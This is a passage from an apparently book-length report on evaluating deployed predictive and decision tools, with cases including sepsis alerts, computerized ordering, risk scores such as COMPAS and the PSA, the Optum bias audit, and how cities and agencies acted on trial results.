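|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0% | **7.5%** | **7.0%** | **6.5%** | **6.0%** |
| B | 12.0% | 11.5% | **10.0%** | **9.5%** | **9.0%** |
| C | 11.0% | 10.5% | 10.0% | **8.5%** | **8.0%** |
| D | 10.0% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 8.5% | **7.0%** |

When group B switches to the software, its death rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, while the rates in C and D, which are still waiting, each fall by 0.5 points. When C switches, only D is left for comparison. Each comparison gives an effect of one point for the software, so two-thirds of the fall from 10.5% to 7.5% was due to a trend unrelated to it.

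Real figures would be less tidy, so statisticians use all the cells at once and fit an equation such as

death rate = hospital's usual level + change shared by all hospitals that quarter + effect of the software

In quarter 5, no group is still waiting for the software. Researchers can still compare D with hospitals that already had it, but the comparison is accurate only if the software's effect stays constant. If staff get better at using it, deaths in the other groups will keep falling faster than the trend, and the comparison will understate the software's effect on deaths in D.

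Random order also lets researchers calculate how likely chance alone was to produce the result. There are 369,600 equally likely ways to assign 12 hospitals to the four positions, and a computer can check how many of them would have given an effect this large if the software did nothing. If managers group the hospitals by region and draw lots only for the order of the four regions, there are just 24 possible orders. Even the most striking result would then occur by chance about 4% of the time if the software did nothing.

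Managers often let keen hospitals go first. This has little effect on the result if those hospitals only have fewer deaths, but it biases the result if they were already improving faster than the others. Other reforms can also bias the result if they follow the same schedule as the software. If each hospital hires specialist sepsis nurses on the day it installs the software, nobody can separate the two effects. A national guideline that reaches all 12 hospitals in quarter 3 doesn't cause this problem, because the comparison between hospitals removes its effect along with the shared trend.

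The product may also change during the rollout. If the vendor releases a new version in quarter 4, group A will have used the old one for two quarters, B for one, and C and D not at all. The estimate then mixes the effects of two versions, one of which is no longer for sale. The design also works poorly for slow outcomes such as graduation, because the waiting groups would start using the product long before the results came in.

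### Hospital records with and without the subsidy

HITECH offered bonuses for electronic records to hospitals across the country, so Dranove and colleagues had no ordinary comparison group. Instead, they compared independent hospitals by their expected bonus as a share of operating costs, and checked whether those with larger shares sped up their purchases more after 2008.

Hospitals that stood to gain more from the subsidy were already slower to buy in 2006, so a simple comparison would have made the subsidy look ineffective. That difference held steady through 2008 and changed after the law passed, which supports the method.

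The share of independent hospitals with an advanced system rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. Without the HITECH subsidy, it would have reached an estimated 67%. A before-and-after comparison would have credited the subsidy with all 29 points of growth, when it contributed an estimated 10. The subsidy raised the average hospital's yearly chance of buying a system by about 70%, but the true figure could be as low as 22%.

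The government paid all the adopters, including those that would have bought a system anyway. It paid an average of $6.2 million to 7.7 adopters for each one that the subsidy persuaded, so each extra adoption cost about $48 million, compared with at least $10 million for a system. Dranove and colleagues estimate that adoption would have reached 77% by 2013 without any subsidy, so the subsidy mostly brought adoption forward by two years.

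If the bonuses also made hospitals use their systems well, as intended, $48 million overstates the cost of each extra adoption. But when Dranove and colleagues wrote in 2014, nobody had established how the bonus rules had affected the quality or cost of care.

The evidence was better for one part of the systems, computerized ordering, in which doctors enter prescriptions and other orders on a screen. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled earlier studies and found about half as many preventable injuries from drugs as with paper orders (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Of the 16 studies, 13 compared a hospital before and after the change, so other safety campaigns may have contributed to the reduction. The analysis also left out studies of children, and the most alarming result had come from a children's hospital.

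### Deaths after computerized ordering

A children's hospital in Pittsburgh switched to computerized ordering in six days. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reports a test of whether the switch saved lives among 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals for specialized care. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). At the old rate, about 15 would have died. Adjusted for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.3 times as high after the switch as before it (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

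An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But five months is less than half of the seasonal cycle, and the children who arrived then may have been sicker in ways the records didn't capture.

The hospital had also changed where it kept its drugs. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) explains that drugs once kept at the bedside were now in the hospital pharmacy, and that doctors spent more time entering orders and less with patients. The study can't separate deaths due to the software from deaths due to the new location of the drugs. If the hospital had switched a few wards at a time, it would have had a comparison group and might have noticed the problem while most children were still under the old system.

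A second children's hospital installed the same product, and deaths in its intensive care unit did not change over the next 13 months. Before the installation, leaders from both hospitals met to work out what had gone wrong at the first, according to Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006), in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*. The second hospital prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and stressed that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face.

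Most other hospitals also reported no change. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients in an academic emergency department* found no change, and describes another study that found the same among 1,291 children in intensive care. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system*, a study of intensive care for adults and teenagers, found no significant improvement within a year.

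The children's hospital at Stanford reported 20% fewer deaths, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 40%. In its press release, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), the hospital acknowledged that other efforts to improve care may have helped.

These results don't refute the one from Pittsburgh. Stanford counted deaths across the whole hospital, which could hide an increase among the few children who need treatment within minutes. The second hospital had deliberately avoided Pittsburgh's mistakes, and Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that Stanford's planners also drew on the experience of other children's hospitals with the same product. Together, the studies suggest that how a hospital installs the software matters more than whether it has it.

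### A sepsis alert in San Diego

In December 2022, two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego began using COMPOSER, a program that predicts sepsis and alerts the patient's nurse. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 705 days before the launch with 145 days after it. They estimated that the alert had cut the death rate among sepsis patients by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) and prevented 22 deaths in five months.

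The actual death rate fell by less than that, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The estimate is larger because the researchers' model forecast a rise to 11.4% without the alert. More than half of the estimated benefit is therefore a forecast increase that didn't happen. The forecast may be right, since the alert launched in winter and the researchers allowed for seasonal effects. But without it, the confidence interval for the change in the death rate runs from a fall of about 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.1.

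The departments also treated more sepsis patients after the launch, about 7.9 a day compared with 7.2. Multiplying these figures by the death rates gives roughly 0.75 deaths a day in both periods. Winter infections could account for the extra patients. The alert could also have led doctors to recognize milder cases that they wouldn't have labeled as sepsis before. Adding patients who were going to recover anyway lowers the death rate without saving anyone. Typical severity scores were the same before and after, which is evidence against an increase in milder cases but doesn't rule it out.

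The change in treatment also looks too small to explain a 1.9-point fall in the death rate. Of the patients treated, 53.4% received the full recommended care, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. If the alert saved lives only by getting full care to those five extra patients in every 100, that care would have to save nearly two in five of them, although only about one sepsis patient in nine was expected to die. Some patients may also have received antibiotics sooner, which this measure would not fully capture, but the true benefit is probably smaller than 1.9 points.

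Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months, because all of the university's emergency departments used the alert. The fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two sites. The researchers know of no other improvement project at the time, but staff may have paid more attention to sepsis because the program was new.

### Judges and the score in Virginia

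Since July 2002, Virginia's judges have received a risk score when they sentence people for drug offenses, theft or fraud. The state had lengthened sentences for violent crime and wanted to free up prison beds by sending a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or other alternatives.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared these defendants with others the score didn't cover, before and after the launch. The state's sentencing commission records every change in sentencing policy, and the researchers found no other change at the time that should have affected only one group. That makes this difference-in-differences study more convincing than most.

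The score had no net effect on how many people went to prison or jail, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. Judges did use it, but they gave less time to people with low scores and more to people with high ones, and the two changes cancelled out. Stevenson and Doleac also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff for an alternative sentence. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

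Judges also tended to be more lenient with young defendants than the score recommended. Young people reoffend more often, so they get high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Using the score raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

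A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance isn't necessarily making a mistake, since sentencing has other aims besides preventing crime. But such decisions make forecasts of a score's benefits unreliable. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation in which an algorithm for bail decisions cut crime by up to 24% without putting more people in jail. That result depends on the algorithm making the decisions, and in Virginia judges gave alternative sentences to fewer than half of the people recommended for one based on their score.

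Statewide averages also hid differences between courts. *Judging Risk* describes Virginia judges' use of the score as highly variable. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities across the state as a whole, but disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the score.

Judges appeared to use the score less as time went on. Stevenson had found a similar pattern after Kentucky's 2011 bail law, when judges released somewhat more people at first, then gradually moved back towards their earlier practice. An evaluation that stopped soon after launch would have missed these changes.

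Virginia piloted a score in six court circuits before launching one statewide, and the other circuits could have served as a comparison. But the sentencing commission changed the score between the pilot and the launch, so Stevenson and Doleac could not treat the two as stages of a single rollout.

### Mecklenburg County's package of reforms

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in June 2014. The research organization MDRC studied the change with funding from Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the score. For *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (2019), Redcross, Henderson and colleagues used an interrupted time series. They predicted what would have happened without the change, based on cases from January 2012 to May 2014, and compared that prediction with what did happen.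 They focused on people arrested in December 2014, six months after the change.

| Outcome | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Money bail in the final decision | 51.1% | 40.4% |
| Release without payment or supervision in the final decision | 36.9% | 46.6% |
| Release without payment or supervision at the first hearing | 18.0% | 29.8% |
| Missed at least one court date | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| New charge before the case ended | 25.3% | 27.7% |

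The county released many more people without money bail. The conviction rate was also about 4 percentage points lower than predicted, perhaps because people who are already out of jail have less reason to plead guilty.

The researchers say the changes had no detectable effect on missed court dates or new charges. But the rate of new charges was 2.4 points above the prediction, and the researchers did not report whether any of the differences were statistically significant because the predictions were too uncertain. Part of the increase may be because police were making far fewer arrests for minor offenses, so a larger share of defendants faced serious charges.

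The score itself can't have caused most of the change in releases. In Mecklenburg County, a magistrate decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant, and staff calculate the score only for people still in jail after that hearing. Yet release by magistrates rose by 11.8 points, more than the 9.7-point rise in the final decisions.

Domestic violence cases are another check, because only a judge, who has the score, can set the terms of release. The rate of money bail at that hearing was 51.2%, close to the predicted 54.0%. These cases aren't typical, but there is no sign in them that the score changed much.

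The county had trained its magistrates and judges at about the same time, and its court leadership changed soon afterwards. It had also used a different risk score since 2011, so its judges were replacing one score with another. The study measures the combined effect of these changes. Liu and colleagues describe this as a common problem, since risk scores are often introduced alongside other reforms.

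Dane County's trial, by contrast, measured what the score and its recommendation added, because the printout was the only planned difference between the two groups. The two studies are therefore compatible. Mecklenburg's results show that a county may be able to cut money bail sharply, but not that it needs the PSA to do so.

The gains may not have lasted. By 2017 Mecklenburg's jail population had returned to about its level before the reforms, although arrests had kept falling.

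### Speed, cost and missed chances

The researchers in these studies relied mostly on records that courts and hospitals already kept, so they had little new data to collect. Redcross and colleagues covered 93,950 cases without enrolling anyone. Their report came out less than five years after the reforms, while Dane County's trial took about six and a half years from its first cases to its final results.

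A before-and-after study can also answer questions that would take a single hospital years to settle with a trial. By Lehr's rule, a trial would need about 4,100 sepsis patients per arm to detect a fall in deaths from 11.4% to 9.5%. San Diego's two departments would take almost three years to treat enough patients for both arms. Boussina and colleagues published their estimate about a year after the launch, but a trial's estimate would have been far more trustworthy.

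None of the six deployments started in random order, and in three of them there were clearly enough sites to do it:

| Deployment | Could the order have been random? | Did the evidence catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| HITECH subsidies | Yes, among thousands of hospitals | No: the 2014 estimate covered adoption, not patients' health |
| Computerized ordering in Pittsburgh | Only ward by ward | As a warning, yes: a second hospital changed its plans for the same product |
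| Sepsis alert in San Diego | Barely, with two departments | In time, but the estimate is weak |
| Kentucky's bail scores | Yes, among courts across the state | Not for the original score, which the state replaced in 2013 |
| Virginia's sentencing scores | Yes, among courts across the state | Partly: the estimate came 17 years after the launch |
| Mecklenburg County's reforms | Perhaps, among magistrates and judges | Partly: for the package, but not for the score |

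Virginia revised its score for nonviolent offenders in 2013, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the revision changed sentences or reoffending, so the older estimate probably still applies despite the 17-year gap. At least 28 states use risk scores in sentencing and could learn from that estimate. But if Virginia had introduced the score to its courts in random order, it could have had a first estimate of the effect on sentences within a year or two.

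## Monitoring and outside audits after deployment

A hospital can check a sepsis model much faster than researchers could evaluate Virginia's sentencing score, because the hospital already stores the model's scores and learns within days which patients had sepsis. About four in five American hospitals with predictive models say they have evaluated or monitored at least a few of them after introducing them. But "monitoring" can mean any of four activities, each of which detects something different.

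| Activity | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it need a comparison group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy | Predictions that are worse than the vendor reported, or that get worse over time | Whether correct predictions help anyone | No |
| Auditing for bias | Errors that fall more heavily on one group of people | Whether decisions would be fairer without the tool | It compares groups of people, but doesn't need anyone without the tool |
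| Collecting incident reports | Sudden or unusual failures, including ones nobody thought to look for | How often failures happen | No |
| Measuring outcomes | A rise or fall in deaths, test scores or arrests | The cause of the change, unless comparable people go without the tool | Yes |

Only measuring outcomes can produce impact evidence, and without a comparison group it leaves the same doubts as San Diego's sepsis study.

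### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Epic owned the model, but each hospital kept the scores alongside its own patients' records, so researchers at the University of Michigan could test it on local data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays and found an accuracy of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, while sending alerts on 18% of all patients. It did better than chance, since it caught 33% of the cases and alerts on a random 18% of patients would have caught 18%. But only about one in eight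 patients with an alert had sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could appear accurate by flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. The Michigan researchers discarded the model's scores from after treatment began.

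Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital should set its own. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The first argument is weak, because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases than the 67% the model already missed. The second has some merit, because those 183 patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly. But staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of them, and an accuracy study can't show whether that is worthwhile.

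Epic began developing a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The published criticism therefore can't have started the redesign, although it may have influenced the result. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

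Four health systems tested an updated version of a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 227,091 hospital visits while the original ran silently in the background. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that the updated version had an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they set each version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the updated version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

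Local checks still mattered because the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the hospital had the blood count that the model needs. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught about 42% of all cases there.

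Staff at these hospitals could see the new alerts, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to decide who had sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, which suggests this problem was small.

Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by testing the new version before any clinician saw its scores. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases under the international definition, staff would have to evaluate almost nine patients to find one with sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis,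 accuracy under the international definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

Neither study measured whether the new version saves lives. Even the original may have been useful when the right staff received its alerts. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial of sepsis alerts in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that used the original model. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the alerts went to both doctors and pharmacists.

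### When cost stands in for illness

Tracking accuracy can also miss a serious flaw if the software accurately predicts the wrong thing. Health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to select these patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program of this kind at a large academic hospital.

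The program predicted each patient's medical costs, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need, automatically selecting patients whose scores were in the top 3%. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, who have better access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. At the cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

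The program came from Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth responded that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The model did predict cost well, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the flaw. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had the program's inputs and scores, along with diagnoses and laboratory results for almost 50,000 patients.

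UnitedHealth also said that doctors were supposed to use their own knowledge of the patient. At this hospital, they did so for patients between the 55th percentile and the automatic cutoff. That might have corrected some of the bias, but only if doctors noticed patients whom the score had underrated.

The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer, which found the same bias in national data on 3.7 million patients. In a test on past records, a version that predicted health as well as cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. The paper doesn't report how many hospitals later received a corrected product.

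The audit also couldn't show how much the bias had harmed anyone's health. Hospitals assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the extra help, and testing that assumption would require comparing patients who got the help with similar patients who didn't.

### COMPAS and two definitions of fairness

Optum's critics identified a mistake that the company could fix. The dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe's risk assessment tool, was harder to resolve because each side had its own reasonable definition of fairness.

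ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained scores for more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Its reporters checked who faced new charges within two years. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported that the tool made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. Of those who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Of those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants had received a low score, compared with 48% of white defendants.

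Northpointe replied that a given score should mean the same thing for defendants of any race, and that its scores roughly did. Among defendants with a medium or high score in ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Groups A and B have 100 defendants each, and 50 people in group A will reoffend, compared with 20 in group B.

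| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Get a high score | 50 | 20 |
| Get a high score and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Share of high scorers who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders who get a high score | 60% | 60% |
| Share of the others who get a high score | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, so the tool is fair by Northpointe's definition. But it is unfair by ProPublica's, because people in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely as those in group B to get a high score. The court could raise group B's rate from 10% to 40%, matching group A's, by giving high scores to 24 more people in group B who will not reoffend. Then only 12 of the 44 high scorers in group B, or 27%, would reoffend, and a high score would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

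Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict follows from arithmetic:

share of non-reoffenders with a high score = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders who get a high score. The score correctly flags p × c of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − v) / v wrong ones, and dividing the wrong flags by 1 − p gives the share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged. If v and c are the same in both groups and p differs, that share must differ too, unless every high scorer reoffends or no reoffender gets a high score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores with many levels.

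In Broward County, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants faced new charges, so COMPAS could not have satisfied both definitions without being close to perfect. Those rates may be biased, because they count charges instead of crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behavior, part of the gap comes from policing.

ProPublica's audit also lacked a comparison group of defendants whose judges didn't see a score. It showed how the tool's errors differed by race, but not whether judges treated Black defendants better or worse with the tool than they would have without it.

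### Why incident reports undercount

A single person who notices a problem can file an incident report without the thousands of records that auditors need. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained that the sepsis model was sending too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). The pause came 14 months before the accuracy study appeared. But no one could tell from the complaints whether the alerts had become less accurate or the hospital had more very sick patients.

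American law requires a medical device manufacturer to tell the FDA if it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and individual doctors have no duty to report anything. These duties do not cover the advisory software that the 2016 law exempted.

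*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. The reports averaged roughly one per device, but most concerned a handful of products. The researchers judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing whether AI devices are safe. It was built around faults in physical equipment and has no good way to record that a model has become less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed.

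The low number of reports could mean that most AI devices are safe, but the FDA can't tell from the reports alone because they don't include how many times doctors used each device. Ten reports might represent ten failures in a thousand uses or in a million.

Many harms also look like ordinary bad outcomes. If a model sends no alert and the patient dies of sepsis, nobody has a reason to blame the software. The researchers at Michigan found 1,709 missed cases only by comparing the Epic model's scores with medical records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, lists the model's errors as a single incident. Reports are better at revealing unusual harms, such as the rare birth defects that led doctors to suspect thalidomide.

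### Why schools have almost no equivalent

American public schools test most pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8, so they have outcome data they could use to monitor software. Few do so, probably in part because the vendor has the records of which pupils used a program and for how long, while the district or state has their test scores. Combining the two takes a privacy agreement and staff time, and the average district would have to repeat the work for more than 2,700 tools.

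Most classroom software also makes no prediction that a school could later check. Wisconsin's dropout score was an exception because researchers could compare it with graduation records.

Incident reporting would help schools even less than it helps hospitals. No national regulator collects reports of software that fails to teach, and teachers would seldom notice such a failure. Schools do hear about visible failures, such as a chatbot giving an offensive answer.

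Even if districts combined usage data with test scores, they would still need to estimate the program's effect by comparing its users with similar pupils who don't have it. But usage data can show that pupils are ignoring a product, as happened with Khanmigo.

### What made vendors change their products

Monitoring can produce results faster than any other study design. Mass General Brigham needed less than six months of scores to test Epic's new model, and Michigan's nurses identified a problem within weeks. But none of these audits estimated how a tool affected patients or defendants, so none provided the evidence of benefit that was missing when the tool was deployed.

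The audits of Epic, Optum and COMPAS were possible because outsiders had data that the vendors didn't control. Michigan had its own records, Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital, and ProPublica relied on Florida's public records law. All three groups published their results, which put pressure on the vendors. Government Technology reports that New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on the date of the journal issue that carried the Optum study. They told the company to show that the program wasn't discriminatory or stop using it.

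Epic, Optum and Northpointe could all update their software, but Northpointe didn't accept that COMPAS scores were unfair, and no update could have satisfied both definitions of fairness. Access, publicity and the ability to update a product may therefore achieve little unless the vendor agrees that the product has a problem.

A better version also helps only the hospitals that install it. In 2023, two emergency departments in Houston were still using Epic's original sepsis model. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it caught 14.7% of cases there, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

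*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside tests of several Epic models. The sepsis model's accuracy averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 between hospitals. The model for predicting which patients will deteriorate scored 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported, so the company's figures weren't always too high. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. But by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations still used the original sepsis model, and 95 used the new one.

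## What decision-makers did when the results arrived

Many hospitals kept using Epic's original sepsis model for years after researchers published evidence of its poor accuracy, so even good evidence can change very little. Researchers know too little about how often this happens, because institutions rarely record what they did after an evaluation.

### Seventy-three trials in American cities

The best general study is *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024). Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to government services, helped 30 US cities run 73 randomized trials of letters, emails and text messages. In one trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines got a simpler letter and others got the usual one. Across all the trials, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city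 wanted from an average of 15% to 16.9%.

Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department what it had done with the results. Cities had adopted a tested message after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The results should have been easy to act on, because the messages were cheap, each city's lawyers had approved them, and the evidence came from the city's own residents.

| Type of trial | Share in which the city adopted the message |
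|---|---|
| Message had no effect or a negative one | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 30% |
| City had not sent a message of this kind before | 12% |
| City already sent one, and the trial changed it | 67% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted what they had tested, though 73 trials are too few to rule out an effect. The adoption rate was about 5 percentage points higher for trials with significant results than for the others, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15 points lower to 26 points higher. Cities did pay some attention to the results. In five of the six cases where they had tested several versions and went on to use one, they chose the most effective.

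The adoption gap between new and existing messages was 55 percentage points, which is much too large to be chance. Experts had expected about 11. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia. A city that already sends a letter every month only has to change the wording, but a city that introduced the letter for the trial has to find staff and set up a routine to keep sending it, and such cities usually sent nothing once the trial ended. Printing costs don't explain the gap, because it was just as large for emails and texts. Differences in how well cities are run don't explain it either, because it also appears between trials within the same city.

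Of the 15 staff who mentioned the results years later, 14 remembered them correctly. When asked what would help them adopt a successful message, city employees ranked support from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. If cities had adopted every effective message, the outcomes they were trying to improve would have risen by an average of 2.7 points, but the actual gain was 0.9 points.

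This study also bears on Pritchett's theory that sponsors avoid trials because bad results would lose them support. These sponsors had little to fear, since a bad result hardly changed a message's chances of being adopted. But a letter doesn't have a large budget at stake, and a city can stop sending one without canceling a contract or retraining staff. Once an institution has installed software, by contrast, inertia probably keeps it in use unless somebody decides to remove it. The city trials can't test that prediction, but Dane County's experience fits it.

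### Dane County kept its score

Dane County made its main decision before it had results. In a December 2019 memo, Clark-Bernhardt ended the randomization and put the risk score into every eligible case from January 3, 2020. The researchers planned to follow defendants for two years, but by then they had followed the last people to enter the trial for only a few days. Clark-Bernhardt promised in the memo that a subcommittee would keep monitoring the score's effectiveness. But once commissioners saw the score in every eligible case, the county had no comparison group for new cases.

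Nine months later, commissioners were using the score routinely while researchers were still compiling the trial's data, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *Supporters, opponents argue racial preconceptions skew pretrial assessments* (2020). Expanding the score's use from half of cases to all of them doesn't seem to have changed much. MDRC's *Pretrial Justice Collaborative Descriptive & Racial Disparity Analysis* (2023) found that the mix of release terms stayed about the same from June 2017 to February 2021, a period that includes the expansion.

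The final results arrived in January 2024 and showed no detectable benefit. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council, the subcommittee responsible for pretrial reform couldn't meet that year because the county lacked staff. In 2026, judges and commissioners still receive a score whenever staff generate one for a first hearing in custody, according to Dane County Pretrial Services. Social workers also use the score to decide how often supervised defendants must report to them. The department tells the public that the tool "reliably predicts" risk, although the trial's researchers suspected that it didn't distinguish well between risky and safe defendants in Dane County.

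The Dane County Community Justice Council has said publicly that the score had no effect in the county, but its *Pretrial Subcommittee Initiatives* page says that using the score with other improvements "is associated with improved outcomes". Both statements could be true, because the second describes packages of reforms like Mecklenburg County's, but that association is not a reason to keep the score itself.

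The Dane County Community Justice Council's *Strategic Plan 2026-2028* (2025) includes an objective to "reevaluate" the score by training staff and writing a new guide to release decisions. One measure of success is that officials apply the score more consistently in similar cases. The plan includes no step to consider dropping the score. More consistent use would help only if the score's recommendations are good, and the trial gave little reason to believe they are.

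Another part of the plan follows more naturally from the trial. The county will study why people miss court and may test ways to help them attend, which makes sense if bail itself has little effect on behavior. In February 2026 Dane County (2026) also announced its participation in a national pretrial program supported by Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the score.

Keeping the score is defensible. It is free apart from staff time, and the trial detected no harm, though it could have missed a small one. The score also never comes up for renewal, so no official has to decide whether to keep it.

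### Peru stopped buying laptops, then bought tablets

According to *And the jury is back* (Ibarrarán, 2012), economists from the Inter-American Development Bank visited Peru's education ministry in 2008 to discuss an older computer project, and officials asked instead for the most rigorous evaluation possible of the laptops. This is evidence against Campbell's theory that officials accept only weak tests of reforms they have promoted.

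But the ministry expanded the program without waiting for the answer. *Evaluación de diseño y ejecución de presupuesto* (Del Mastro Vecchione, 2012), an evaluation for Peru's finance ministry, describes three stages of expansion. The program began in 2007 with one laptop per child in rural schools that had a single teacher. It added shared laptops in larger primary schools in November 2009 and in secondary schools in December 2010, and eventually covered every state school in the country. By 2012 Peru had distributed more than 800,000 laptops and spent over $200 million, about four times the cost of its first order.

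The first results from Peru's laptop program came out in February 2012. That July, Sandro Marcone, who by then ran the program, said the ministry was "not going to do another macro project of this type" (Bajak, 2012, *Peru's ambitious laptop program gets mixed grades*).

The trial may not have been the main reason. Marcone blamed the decision to hand out computers without preparing teachers, and questioned whether the researchers' paper-and-pencil tests had measured the right skills. The ministry also had discouraging results from a 2011 national survey, in which teachers used the laptops in only 16% of single-teacher primary schools. The program had already reached every state school, so there was also less left to buy.

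Oscar Becerra, who ran the program until 2011, denied that it had failed and called the early gains in abstract reasoning "spectacular". Campbell would have expected a successor to find it easier to change course than the official who launched the program.

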